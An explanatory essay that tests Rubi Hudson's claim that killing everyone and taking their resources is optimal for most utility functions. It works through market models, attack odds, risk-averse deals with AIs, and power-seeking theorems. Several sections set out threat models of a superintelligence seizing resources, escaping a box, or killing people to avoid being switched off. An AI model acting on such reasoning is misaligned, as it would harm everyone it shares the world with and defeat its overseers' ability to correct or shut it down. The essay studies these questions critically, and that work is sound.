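# Is killing everyone else and taking their resources optimal for most utility functions, and why do economic models leave the option out?

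## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Most economic theory describes people and firms that get what they want by making and trading things, and rarely includes robbery or killing among their options. In *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* (June 2024), Rubi Hudson wrote that "killing everybody and taking their stuff is optimal behavior for most utility functions", and that agents in most economic models refrain only "because they can't according to the model". A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Hudson was then a doctoral student in economics at the University of Toronto who did research on AI safety. The post, on the forum LessWrong, addressed economists who doubted that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival.

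### The occasion

The economist Tyler Cowen of George Mason University had provoked it. In April 2023, in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen replied to Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who thought that natural selection probably favours the AIs and who put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked why not apply them here before leaping to such conclusions. The next month he argued against the worriers on the podcast EconTalk, an appearance he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). He said there that in some 20 years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done." The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes more of the conversation, in which Cowen asked for a mathematical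 model of the process by which the world is supposed to end. He pointed out that anyone can look at many models of COVID and climate change and decide whether to like them, and that researchers then test those models against data.

The complaint was a little too strong. LessWrong's index page *Economics* lists a post of 26 April 2023 about a paper in which the economist Chad Jones models the trade-off between economic growth and existential risk from AI. But Jones asked how much danger is worth accepting for the sake of growth, not how the danger comes about, which was Cowen's question. Some who replied to Cowen doubted that anyone could build a model that answered it. One commenter imagined going back ten million years to model the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals did not share a continent, and there was no trend to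 extrapolate. Another reader built a small simulation and sent it to Cowen, who agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

Hudson thought that the AI-safety community had largely ignored the challenge. That is somewhat unfair, since *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* includes a worked example. Hudson had modest aims in adding a kill option to a market model. Doing so felt "almost like cheating", but it might force people who reject the claim to say where they really disagree.

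Economists have since done more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) organises scenarios ranging from human extinction to general abundance, and Henry Thompson has modelled a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every task) that preys on humans. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) welcomed Thompson's paper but complained that the "doomer types" were still falling short. Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that by September 2026 Cowen was challenging the doomers to make predictions that people could invest on.

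### Three claims in one

Hudson's remark contains three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that taking everything is an agent's best choice whenever it is possible. Hudson supports this with a theorem about a market in which a superintelligence can kill all other consumers before trade begins. A counterexample would be an agent that was guaranteed to succeed at taking everything but still did better by trading.

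Hudson also claims that this holds for *most* utility functions. There are infinitely many utility functions, so "most" has no clear meaning without a way to count or weight them, and Hudson doesn't give one. The theorem covers the broad class of functions for which more of any good is always better, but that class need not be a majority. The claim is closely related to instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, are useful for almost any final goal.

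The remaining claim is that economic models exclude violence by assumption rather than deriving its absence as a result. The usual assumption is secure property rights, under which nobody can take what another owns and enforcement takes no resources. For the absence of violence to be a result, agents in the model would have to be able to take from each other and choose not to, for example because fighting would lose them more than they gained, or because a living neighbour is worth more to them than a dead one's belongings. Hudson's claim covers only most economic models, so it isn't refuted by a few that include force. The agents' choices in those few models are more informative, particularly since Hudson also writes that models of AI risk "all show" an incentive to kill.

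### The vocabulary, with eggs and bread

Suppose Ann owns 8 eggs and 2 loaves, and her neighbour Ben owns 2 eggs and 8 loaves. Their *endowments* are what they own before any trade or taking. Each neighbour's utility is their number of eggs times their number of loaves, so both start with a utility of 16 and would prefer a more balanced mix. Ann and Ben form an *exchange economy*, in which agents trade fixed endowments at market prices and nothing is produced.

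At a price of one egg per loaf, Ann gives Ben 3 eggs for 3 loaves. Both end with 5 of each and a utility of 25. This is an *equilibrium*, a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. If Ann swapped one more egg for a loaf, she would have 4 eggs and 6 loaves, and her utility would fall to 24.

The outcome is also *Pareto efficient*, which means that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. This is a weak standard, because it would also be met if Ann had all 10 eggs and all 10 loaves and Ben had nothing. Ann's utility would then be 100, and anything Ben got back would have to come from her. The efficiency of markets therefore gives Ann no reason to prefer trade to robbery.

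Robbery can fail. Economists compare risky options by their *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Say that Ann has a probability *p* of ending up with everything and otherwise loses all she has. Robbery then has an expected utility of 100*p*, while trade gives her a certain 25, so robbery is better if *p* is above one in four. Now let Ann's utility be the square root of eggs times loaves. She still ranks all certain baskets in the same order, but trade scores 5 and successful robbery scores 10, so she needs better than even odds. Both functions favour robbery when success is certain, but only the first favours it when *p* is between one in four and one in two. This complication does not arise in Hudson's model, because the AI's attack always succeeds.

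*Satiation* is the point beyond which more goods add nothing to an agent's utility. If Ann can use only five eggs and five loaves before the rest spoils, and trade gives her that much, she gains nothing by robbing Ben. Hudson accepts this exception and is fairly optimistic about giving AI systems goals that they can satisfy without violence. But Hudson expects these AIs to lose out in competition with AIs that lack such limits, which would gain more influence over the world and which people would choose over the limited ones.

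Economic models account for time with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next period is worth today. At a factor of 0.9, £10 next year is worth £9 now, and £10 the year after is worth £8.10. If a tenant will pay a landlord £10 a year for ever, starting next year, the rent is worth £90 today at a factor of 0.9 but only £10 at a factor of 0.5. If the landlord could instead take £50 of the tenant's savings tonight and lose the tenant, a patient landlord with a factor of 0.9 would leave the savings alone, but an impatient one with a factor of 0.5 would take them.

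### Taking, disabling, killing

The slogan combines four acts: taking goods, disabling their owner, killing the owner, and killing everyone. In Hudson's model, the AI either kills all the other consumers and gets their goods, or does neither. Its utility depends only on the goods it consumes, so if it could take everything and leave the others alive, it would reach the same utility as by killing them. The theorem therefore gives a reason for taking the goods, but it involves killing only because Hudson's model combines the two in one option.

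Outside the model, taking someone's goods, disabling him, killing him and killing everyone each need a separate reason. Ann has a reason to take Ben's bread if it is useful to her and easier to seize than to buy. She can do this without meeting him, by picking his lock while he is at work. Disabling Ben makes sense if he would resist or try to take the bread back. Killing him makes sense only if it achieves something that disabling him would not. For example, guarding and feeding him as a prisoner might take too many resources, or he might escape. Killing everyone requires a reason that applies even to people who own little and threaten nobody, and that outweighs whatever they could still produce.

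Writers on AI risk do not always distinguish these acts. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* uses "disempowerment" to cover both perpetual oppression and extinction, as was conceded in a reply to a comment about the ambiguity. According to the reply, the ambiguity could affect only the argument's premise about instrumental convergence. That premise is the one that matters for Hudson's claim, because a goal may favour controlling people without favouring their deaths.

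Thompson's model illustrates how much taking people's resources can differ from killing them. In the abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted, a superintelligence bent on acquisition refrains from "full predation" under surprisingly weak conditions. If humans can flee to a rival superintelligence, competition tempers the predation. If a monopolist has them trapped, it has a stake in all their future output, so it behaves like a rational autocrat. If it has no long-term stake, humans can still withhold future output, which gives it a reason to trade on credit instead of stealing. Humans fare worse in each successive case, but in all three their output gives the superintelligence a reason to keep them alive. This is a direct exception to Hudson's "all show", but it depends on humans making something the superintelligence wants, and nobody in Hudson's market makes anything. A reader of Hudson's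 post asked for an extension that adds production.

Taking people's resources does kill them when they cannot live without those resources. Hudson gives the example of taking all of the Earth's land and atmosphere. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* uses the example of sunlight, and estimates that Earth's share would be about 5 parts in 10 billion of a superintelligence's income. It compares asking for that share to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion, and argues that he would refuse. The comparison shows that a share being tiny is not enough reason for its holder to give it up, but it doesn't rule out other reasons. An agent that did keep the sunlight would kill everyone on Earth, even though it had no use for their deaths.

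An agent might also kill to remove a threat rather than to gain goods. In *I think we will be ok*, Joshua Gans describes a conference on the economics of AI at which quite a few participants feared that a superintelligence would see humans as a possible threat to its existence and remove them. Satiation doesn't rule out this motive, because an agent with all the goods it can use may still fear losing them or being switched off.

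### What "optimal" means

An optimal act is the one that scores highest on the agent's own utility function, not necessarily the one that is morally right. Still, Hudson's claim sounds much like a well-known thought experiment in moral philosophy, Robert Nozick's utility monster. *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* discusses this creature, whose gain from each further good never shrinks. Utilitarianism, as traditionally read, judges acts by the total utility of everyone affected, so it would justify the monster in killing other people and taking their things. Many people find this absurd and count it against the theory.

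Hudson's claim doesn't involve adding up people's utilities. If Ann's and Ben's utilities are comparable, and each is eggs times loaves, their total is 50 after trade and 100 after robbery. If each is instead the fourth root of that product, the total is about 4.5 after trade and 3.2 after robbery. A utilitarian would approve of the robbery in the first case and condemn it in the second, but in both cases Ann's own utility is highest when she has all the eggs and loaves.

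Killing everyone could be optimal for most utility functions and still not happen. Hudson discusses objections that accept the claim but deny the danger. One is that AI may be unable to kill everyone, perhaps because other AIs keep it in check. Hudson admits that the model does not address this, but worries that an AI running many copies of itself could gain a massive technological edge, and expects AIs that each want humans dead to find a way to divide the resources. Another objection is that developers will choose a safe utility function rather than a random one. Hudson answers that nobody has a specification for a function that is both safe and useful, or would know how to implement it.

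The last objection is that the language models of 2024 did not behave like maximisers of a utility function. Hudson agreed, but expected companies to build agents that search through many possible actions and rate the outcomes against a goal, because such systems perform better. Companies have since put AI agents into wide use. This does not show that the agents maximise anything as stable as a utility function, and if they do not, a theorem about maximisers is a poor guide to their behaviour.

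## A market model in which one agent may kill the rest

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* starts from an exchange economy with *n* consumers and *m* goods. Every consumer starts with some of every good and cares only about the goods it consumes. Hudson assumes that more of any good always raises a consumer's utility, that each further unit adds no more utility than the one before, and that utility changes continuously with the amounts consumed.

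Each good has a price, which everyone takes as given. Let W₁ be the market value of consumer 1's endowment, W₂ that of consumer 2's, and so on. In the ordinary model, a consumer can spend exactly what its endowment would sell for:

spending of consumer *i* = Wᵢ

The market *clears* when consumers want exactly as much of each good as there is. If it clears while everyone buys the best basket they can afford, the prices and baskets form a *Walrasian equilibrium*. Levin's lecture notes, *General Equilibrium* (2006), describe this economy with a story that suits Hudson's purpose. The world is about to end, everyone will consume what they have, and there is one chance to trade beforehand. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that such an economy has an equilibrium, under assumptions much like Hudson's.

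Hudson then makes consumer 1 a superintelligent AI and gives it a switch, *k*. Before trade begins, the AI either leaves the other consumers alone (*k* = 0) or kills them all and takes their goods (*k* = 1). Its budget becomes:

spending of the AI = W₁ + *k*(W₂ + W₃ + … + Wₙ)

When *k* is 0, the AI has its ordinary budget, and when *k* is 1, it owns everything. No other agent has a switch or can respond to the AI's. In equilibrium, the AI chooses its best combination of *k* and basket, any survivors choose their best baskets, and the market clears.

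### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that an equilibrium in which the AI kills everybody always exists, and that no other equilibrium gives the AI higher utility.

In the proof of the first part, *k* is 1, so the AI owns all the goods. The market clears if the AI wants to keep exactly those goods at the going prices. Hudson's sketch of the proof assumes that such prices exist, and a standard result, the second welfare theorem, shows that they do. In Levin's version of the theorem, if goods are allocated Pareto-efficiently, then there are prices at which nobody wants to trade. The allocation here is trivially efficient because the only living agent owns everything.

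The second part follows from comparing the AI's baskets of goods across equilibria. In any other equilibrium with *k* = 1, the AI consumes the same goods. In an equilibrium with *k* = 0, it has no more of any good than if it had taken everything, so it cannot be better off.

The first part has a small gap. Hudson assumes diminishing returns for each good separately, but the second welfare theorem needs a stronger condition on whole baskets of goods. An AI could gain less from each extra egg and from each extra loaf, and still prefer 20 eggs and no bread to 10 of each. (One such utility function is 1 − exp(−x − x²/2 − y − y²/2), for x eggs and y loaves.) After killing everyone, this AI would want to sell all of one good to buy more of the other, whatever the prices, but there would be nobody to sell to, so the market could not clear. Levin's assumption, which applies to whole baskets, closes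 the gap. The AI has the same motive to kill under either assumption, because having everything is still better than having part of it.

In the example of eggs and bread, suppose the AI has Ann's 8 eggs and 2 loaves, and the humans have Ben's 2 eggs and 8 loaves. If each side's utility is the square root of eggs times loaves, trade gives the AI a utility of 5, while killing the humans and taking their food gives it 10.

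### Can the AI be indifferent?

Hudson adds that sparing humanity can tie with killing it when the AI "already gets everything it wants anyway". The theorem's assumptions rule this out. The humans own some of every good, so they have something to spend, and they spend all of it because they always want more. They end up with goods the AI would have liked. Killing them is therefore strictly better for the AI, and there is no equilibrium in which they survive. Hudson's proof allows a tie only because it uses a weaker assumption, that extra goods never lower utility.

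So the remark holds only under satiation, which the theorem rules out. Suppose that the AI has all it wants with 4 eggs and 4 loaves, and buys no more. It can get these by trade or by killing, so it is indifferent between the two. But then no price clears the market. At one egg per loaf, for example, the AI's endowment is worth 10 eggs and it spends only 8, while the humans spend their whole 10 on 5 of each good, which leaves one egg and one loaf unsold.

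*Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (2026) describes this as a general obstacle to equilibrium in economies with satiated agents. One repair is a *dividend equilibrium*, in which agents may receive some income on top of the value of what they own. A dividend worth 2 eggs would let the humans buy 6 of each good, and the market would clear. Peace is then possible, but the AI is indifferent between sparing the humans and killing them, so it would spare them if attacking had even a slight disadvantage and kill them if it feared them even slightly.

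### The best deal short of killing

The AI could peacefully get a utility higher than 5. It gets 5 because Hudson has it accept the market price, an odd assumption for a superintelligence that owns half the world's goods. Suppose instead that it can make the humans one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Without trade, the humans' 2 eggs and 8 loaves give them a utility of 4. They would accept any basket slightly better than 4 eggs and 4 loaves, so the AI could keep almost 6 of each. No deal that the humans would knowingly accept could give it more than that, but by killing them it could also take the remaining 4 of each.

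A reader of the post suggested a way around this limit. People's beliefs sometimes violate the laws of probability, and when they do, people may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. A superintelligence could notice this and win people's goods bet by bet, which philosophers call a money pump. The reader argued that if people became wary and refused to trade, the AI could profit only by taking their stuff. An AI that ran the pump successfully would end up with everything and have no reason to use the switch.

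### When the attack can fail

With this utility function, Ann needed better than even odds to prefer robbery, and so does an AI that loses everything if its attack fails. Now suppose fighting also destroys a share *d* of all goods, and let *p* again be the chance of success. Victory gives the AI a utility of 10(1 − *d*), so the expected utility of attacking is 10*p*(1 − *d*). This exceeds the 5 it gets from trade only if *p*(1 − *d*) is above one half. If fighting destroys a fifth of the goods, the AI needs a better than 62.5% chance of winning to prefer attacking. If fighting destroys half of them, attacking is no better than trade even if victory is certain.

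The general condition is that an attack pays only if

*p*(1 − *d*) > *s*

where *s* is the share of total wealth that the AI gets by trading. (This simple form depends on both sides wanting goods in the same proportions, and on the AI's utility doubling when its whole basket doubles.) An AI with 90% of the wealth therefore faces a bar of 0.9. Even a 95% chance of victory is too low for it if fighting destroys more than about a twentieth of the goods. At the other extreme, an AI that gets 1% of the wealth would attack on odds of little better than one in a hundred. The AI most tempted to attack is one that is strong and poor.

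Whether the AI should attack also depends a lot on what happens if it fails. Suppose the humans only refuse to trade with it afterwards, so it keeps its 8 eggs and 2 loaves and has a utility of 4. If fighting destroys nothing, attacking then has an expected utility of 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which is more than the 5 it gets from trading whenever *p* is above one in six. When failure left the AI with nothing, *p* had to be above one in two.

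A risk-averse AI needs a higher chance of victory before it prefers attacking to trading. The AI so far has been risk-neutral, since it values a half chance of 10 of each good the same as a certain 5 of each. If its utility is instead the fourth root of the product of eggs and loaves, trade gives it a utility of about 2.24 and victory without destruction about 3.16, so it needs a 71% chance of winning. The table shows the chance of victory above which attacking is better than trading for both kinds of AI.

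| Share of wealth from trade | Risk-neutral, nothing destroyed | Risk-neutral, a fifth destroyed | Risk-averse, nothing destroyed | Risk-averse, a fifth destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.5% | 32% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 71% | 79% |
| 90% | 90% | never pays | 95% | never pays |

When victory is certain, risk aversion doesn't affect the decision, so both AIs attack whenever the goods that survive the fighting are worth more than their share from trade.

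### Paying an AI not to attack

Some researchers hope to use risk aversion as a safety measure. Anna Salamon described an early version of the idea in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She imagined an AI stuck in a box. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. It could instead cooperate and receive a reward. The AI tries to escape only if that has higher expected utility than cooperating, and for some goals even a modest reward is enough to make it cooperate. Salamon's example is an AI that values copies of a particular genome, but only up to a maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for that many copies, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole.

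Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) puts prices on such deals. Take an AI with goals its developers did not intend and a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it is risk-neutral, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling, which is the break-even condition again. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes training AIs towards the utility function

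u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its aversion to risk. With α at 0.01, the AI would choose peace for about $394, or some 10 cents a day, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that humans would pay. With α ten thousand times smaller, the price would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which is still affordable for the labour of a superintelligence.

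The price is so low because this utility function can never exceed 1, and $394 already brings it to 0.98, so the rest of the universe can add only the last 0.02. But more resources always raise this AI's utility, and if it were sure of winning it would kill everyone for that 0.02, as in Hudson's theorem. Forethought accepts that the method fails once an AI is nearly certain of success, and hopes to make deals with weaker AIs first and have them help align the stronger ones. Salamon likewise described deals as possible only with AIs of intermediate power, because a weak AI is no threat and a very powerful one has a better chance of escaping than of seeing humans keep their promise.

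Too much risk aversion can lead an AI to steal small amounts. Forethought gives the example of an AI that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α at 0.01 it cooperates, but a much more risk-averse AI would try to steal the $10. People would still have to guard their property against such an AI, even though it would not be trying to take everything.

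It is also unclear whether developers could teach an AI the right attitude to risk. They can train it only on small gambles, and the caution it learns would have to carry over to gambles with astronomical stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* studies this problem in a small language model, Qwen3-8B.

### What else the result depends on

Hudson invited critics to say which simplifying assumption was responsible for the result. An obvious candidate is that the AI is certain to win and loses nothing in the process. Another is that only one agent has the switch, so the AI need not fear that someone stronger will take its winnings. (Economists have studied a "jungle" economy, in which everyone can take from anyone weaker.) A third is that the model has only one period, so the AI has no reputation to protect and no future trade to preserve by keeping others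 alive.

The model also has no production. The reader who asked for it to be added pointed out that humans might have a *comparative advantage* in some goods, which means that they give up less of other goods to make them than the AI would. The AI might then get a better basket of goods by letting them live, or even by making them more productive. In the example, the AI gets all of a fixed stock if it kills the humans and half if it trades with them. If the humans' work more than doubled the stock, half of it would be worth more to the AI than all of the original stock.

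The AI also does not care what happens to anyone else. Suppose instead that it values its own goods as before, but having the humans alive adds 6 to its utility. Trade is now worth 11 and killing them is still worth 10, so it spares them. This AI wants more of every good without limit, just like Hudson's. The theorem does not cover it because Hudson considers only utility functions that depend solely on the agent's own consumption, a much narrower class than all the utility functions an agent could have.

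### Hudson's three objections

Hudson thought that the three objections which accept the claim but deny the danger were considerably stronger than disputing whether taking everything is optimal.

The first, that AI will be unable to kill everyone, amounts to saying that *p* is low. Hudson would count this as a major step forward in the debate, because people who rely on it should want *p* to stay low. They should support limits on how powerful AI models become and how widely companies deploy them. If they dislike such limits because society would lose benefits, they have a reason to want the alignment problem solved quickly. Hudson was also unimpressed by the hope that AIs will keep one another in check as humans do, since humans still ruthlessly exploit livestock.

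Hudson cites Ely and Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) as a formal model of how AIs might gain power. In their economy, software determines how a firm's output is split between new machines and goods for people. New machines run the same software as the old ones, so software that makes slightly too many machines spreads faster. If buyers could see what software a machine ran, they would pay less for machines running software that overproduces machines, and that software would die out. But if buyers have only imperfect signals of a machine's behaviour, they will miss a small enough deviation. Such deviations spread, and in the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

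This is a strong result, but it gives limited support to Hudson's reply. The machines in the model do not fight people or compete with them directly, and all trade is at market prices. The model shows how people could lose everything in an economy with secure property rights, but not that an AI could win a war or would want to start one.

On the second, that developers will choose a safe utility function, Hudson suggests a compromise with people who expect this to be easy. AI companies would have to show that a goal is safe before giving it to an agent, which would be a small burden if safe goals are easy to find. Hudson complains that nobody has a specification for such a goal. One commenter pointed to two outlines of how to create one but agreed that no detailed version existed. Forethought aims for something less demanding. It argues that risk aversion is a broad target, so even a loose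 approximation would make deals possible, and that risk-averse AIs could be about as useful as risk-neutral ones. Hudson fears that AIs with limited wants would lose out to rivals, but if Forethought is right, risk-averse AIs need not lose out to less cautious ones.

The third is that language models do not maximise a utility function. Hudson thought that anyone who relied on this should be terrified by the work going into AI agents, and wanted companies to promise not to build agents until they knew how to align them.

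*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides better evidence on the objection. It asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or saving the lives of people from different countries. A utility function fitted to each model's choices predicted further choices with 94% accuracy on average, so in that sense the models do have utility functions.

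Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who did not know the promised outcomes compared pairs of entries, one written for an outcome the model had ranked high and one for an outcome it had ranked low. The entries for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since entries written after a plain appeal for effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. When winning would fund something harmful, the models did worse than with no sponsor, winning only 40.5%.

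So a utility function can describe a model's stated choices very well and still have no visible effect on how hard the model works for the outcomes it ranks highest. That favours the objection, and it is a reason not to infer a motive to seize resources from a model's stated preferences. But the tasks were short pieces of writing for a sponsor who existed only in the prompt, so they are weak evidence about agents that pursue a goal over many steps and could gain real resources by doing so.

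## How many utility functions favour taking everything

Hudson's theorem covers only agents that care about nothing but their own goods, whereas the slogan is about "most utility functions". Counting the functions on each side cannot test the slogan, because both counts are infinite. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many utility functions make the first act better and infinitely many make the second better. If a group of outcomes that the first act makes more likely each have a utility of 2, and every other outcome has a utility of 1, then the first act is better. Any number above 1 works in place of 2, so there are infinitely many such functions. The same method gives infinitely many functions that make the second act better.

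Researchers get round this in two ways. One is to take a single utility function, reassign its values among the outcomes in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each act. The other is to draw a utility function at random and calculate the probability that the agent will prefer each act. Both methods assume that every outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent wants. Neither shows what share of the agents people actually build will prefer to take everything, which is often the question that matters.

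### Drives and convergent goals

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would have reasons to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and gather resources. A system that wants only paperclips has a reason to survive, because it expects there to be fewer paperclips if it is destroyed. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

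Bostrom paired this with the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He later concluded that even an AI that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove possible threats. Humans might be threats, and their bodies contain matter the AI could use. This is close to Hudson's slogan, but Bostrom wrote of "a wide range" of goals and did not try to count them.

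### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a model. It divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent spreads its resources over the regions and acts in each one. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and its actions may use up resources or yield more. Its utility is the sum of what it gets from the final state of each region.

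An agent that doesn't care what happens in one region, such as the one where humans live, will still extract resources from it if two conditions hold. The extraction must yield more resources than it uses, as solar panels do when they generate more energy than it took to make them. The extra resources must also let the agent do better elsewhere. The same is true of an agent that cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose from any change to the region.

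Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. Each region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose its own region is 0000 and the humans' is 1010. If it leaves the humans alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to flip the other two, and it ends with two ones. If it burns the humans' four bits, it can flip all four of its own.

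An agent that valued keeping the humans' row at exactly 1010 at 3 would leave it alone, since burning it gains only 2. But an agent can care about a region without caring about the people in it. If it wants ones everywhere, it will flip or burn nearly every zero in the humans' row, and people who liked the row as it was will still lose out.

This condition doesn't give a count of utility functions, but we can use the bits to estimate one. Each bit can be one, zero or burnt, so the humans' row has 81 possible states. If an agent's preferences among them are random, the chance that it likes the present state best is 1 in 81, and with longer rows the chance soon becomes negligible. Almost every utility function would then give the agent some reason to interfere, either to get resources or to rearrange the region as it prefers. However, many of the 81 states might suit the humans equally well.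 If the only two states are "the humans are alive" and "the humans are dead", half of all random preferences favour keeping the humans alive. The answer depends heavily on how finely we divide up the outcomes, and the mathematics doesn't determine which division is right.

In the model, the agent trades only while trade brings in more than force does. Some writers had hoped that powerful AIs would trade with people because both sides gain, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares think trade would bring in more only if the AI were not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They also argue that an AI would take Earth's energy even though there is more in space, unless collecting it used more energy than it yielded.

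The model leaves out the agent's own dependence on others. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, points out that an AI needs power stations, chip factories and people to replace broken parts, and that it may not understand all of these well enough to know what it can safely destroy. Neyer, who had worked on data centres at Google, concludes that looking after other agents may be a convergent goal. Richard Ngo replied that this is a good argument against killing humans suddenly but not against gradually automating them away, and that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people. Neyer's objection and Ngo's reply both depend on what the agent needs from others and for how long, and counting utility functions cannot determine this.

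### Four rankings out of six

The best-known theorem about "most" goals comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Its core is a simple count. Suppose that one act leads to outcome A, and another leads to a choice between B and C. An agent can rank three outcomes in six ways without ties:

| Ranking, best first | Better act |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | the one leading to A |
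| A, C, B | the one leading to A |
| B, A, C | the one leading to a choice |
| B, C, A | the one leading to a choice |
| C, A, B | the one leading to a choice |
| C, B, A | the one leading to a choice |

The act that leads to a choice between B and C is better in four of the six rankings. The act that leads only to A is better when A ranks first. Swapping A with B in such a ranking gives one that favours the other act, and swapping A with C gives another. By this symmetry, each goal that favours the act leading only to A has two counterparts that favour the act leading to a choice.

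Turner and colleagues extend this to agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. They say an act "tends to" be optimal if, for every reward function, shuffling the rewards among the states produces at least as many versions that favour that act as favour the alternative. They prove that an act tends to be optimal when the paths open after it include a copy of the paths open after the alternative, with the states relabelled, and the agent has no other way of reaching those states. For agents that care about their long-run average reward, it is enough to compare the places where they could end up.

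Shutdown is like outcome A, because a machine that is off stays in one state for ever. If the machine could settle in any of a thousand other states by staying on, shutdown is best in only 1 of every 1,001 rankings. In Pac-Man, most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, even though most of those functions are unrelated to the game's normal score.

The theorem defines *power* as the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent can do from its current state. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, and an agent free to settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3. An agent can have power in this sense without making anyone else worse off, so the theorem doesn't show that most goals favour killing everyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources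 at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking power disempowers others.

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner went further and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. By then he had results for agents that do not choose optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, gives the example of a rule with a dial numbered 1 to 6. The rule picks A if the dial is at 1 and B otherwise, so it picks B at five settings out of six even though it optimises nothing. The result depends on the dial being able to redirect the rule from A to B. It does not hold for a "stubborn" rule that picks A at every setting. An agent that refuses to kill, whatever its other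 goals, would be stubborn in this sense, and the theorems would not apply to its choice about killing.

### Sparing people keeps the option of killing them

If we count utility functions for the act of killing itself, more of them favour restraint. In an example from Turner and colleagues, optimal robots in a room with a vase tend not to break it straight away, because they can break it later but cannot undo the damage. Killing is also irreversible, and an agent that spares its neighbours now can still kill them later.

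Suppose an agent can bring about any of four worlds, two with other people and two without, and loses nothing by waiting. If it kills everyone now, it can choose only between the two worlds without people. If it spares them, it can still choose any of the four, so killing now is never better. In half of all possible rankings of the four worlds, the agent's favourite has people in it, and killing them now would rule that world out. In the other half, the agent can do just as well by killing them later.

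This changes if the neighbours can close off the agent's options, for example by switching it off, which adds a fifth possible outcome. If there is a very slight risk of being switched off, killing now is better whenever a world without people is the best of the five outcomes, which is true for two-fifths of the rankings. If the neighbours will certainly switch the agent off if it spares them, it has to compare that outcome with the two worlds it could reach by killing. Killing is then better in two-thirds of the rankings, as in the original count.

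| Chance that people switch the agent off if spared | Share of rankings in which killing now is better |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Very slight | 2 in 5 |
| Certain | 2 in 3 |

The middle figure depends on how many worlds of each sort there are. With eight worlds that include people instead of two, it falls to 2 in 11. Gallow gives a reason to think there might be many such worlds, since other agents tend to create more choices. The agent might also be able to lock its neighbours up instead of killing them. If that removes the danger and uses few resources, the agent can still reach all four worlds, and killing its neighbours at once is never better.

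### What the utility function is about

The count also depends on what the agent can care about. The utility functions that Hudson's theorem covers depend only on the agent's own goods, and all of them favour taking everything.

Now suppose utility depends on the whole outcome, including who is alive, and an agent must choose between a world where it has all the goods and everyone else is dead and a world where it has half and the others live. If we know nothing else about its desires, it is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow proves this for any two acts in a one-off decision. He calls a decision "small world" if different acts could lead to the same outcome, so that the agent cannot care which act led to it, and "grand world" if the act is part of the outcome. He argues that real agents face grand-world decisions. For example, an AI that loves calculating pi might not want to stop calculating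 in order to kill people and use their atoms.

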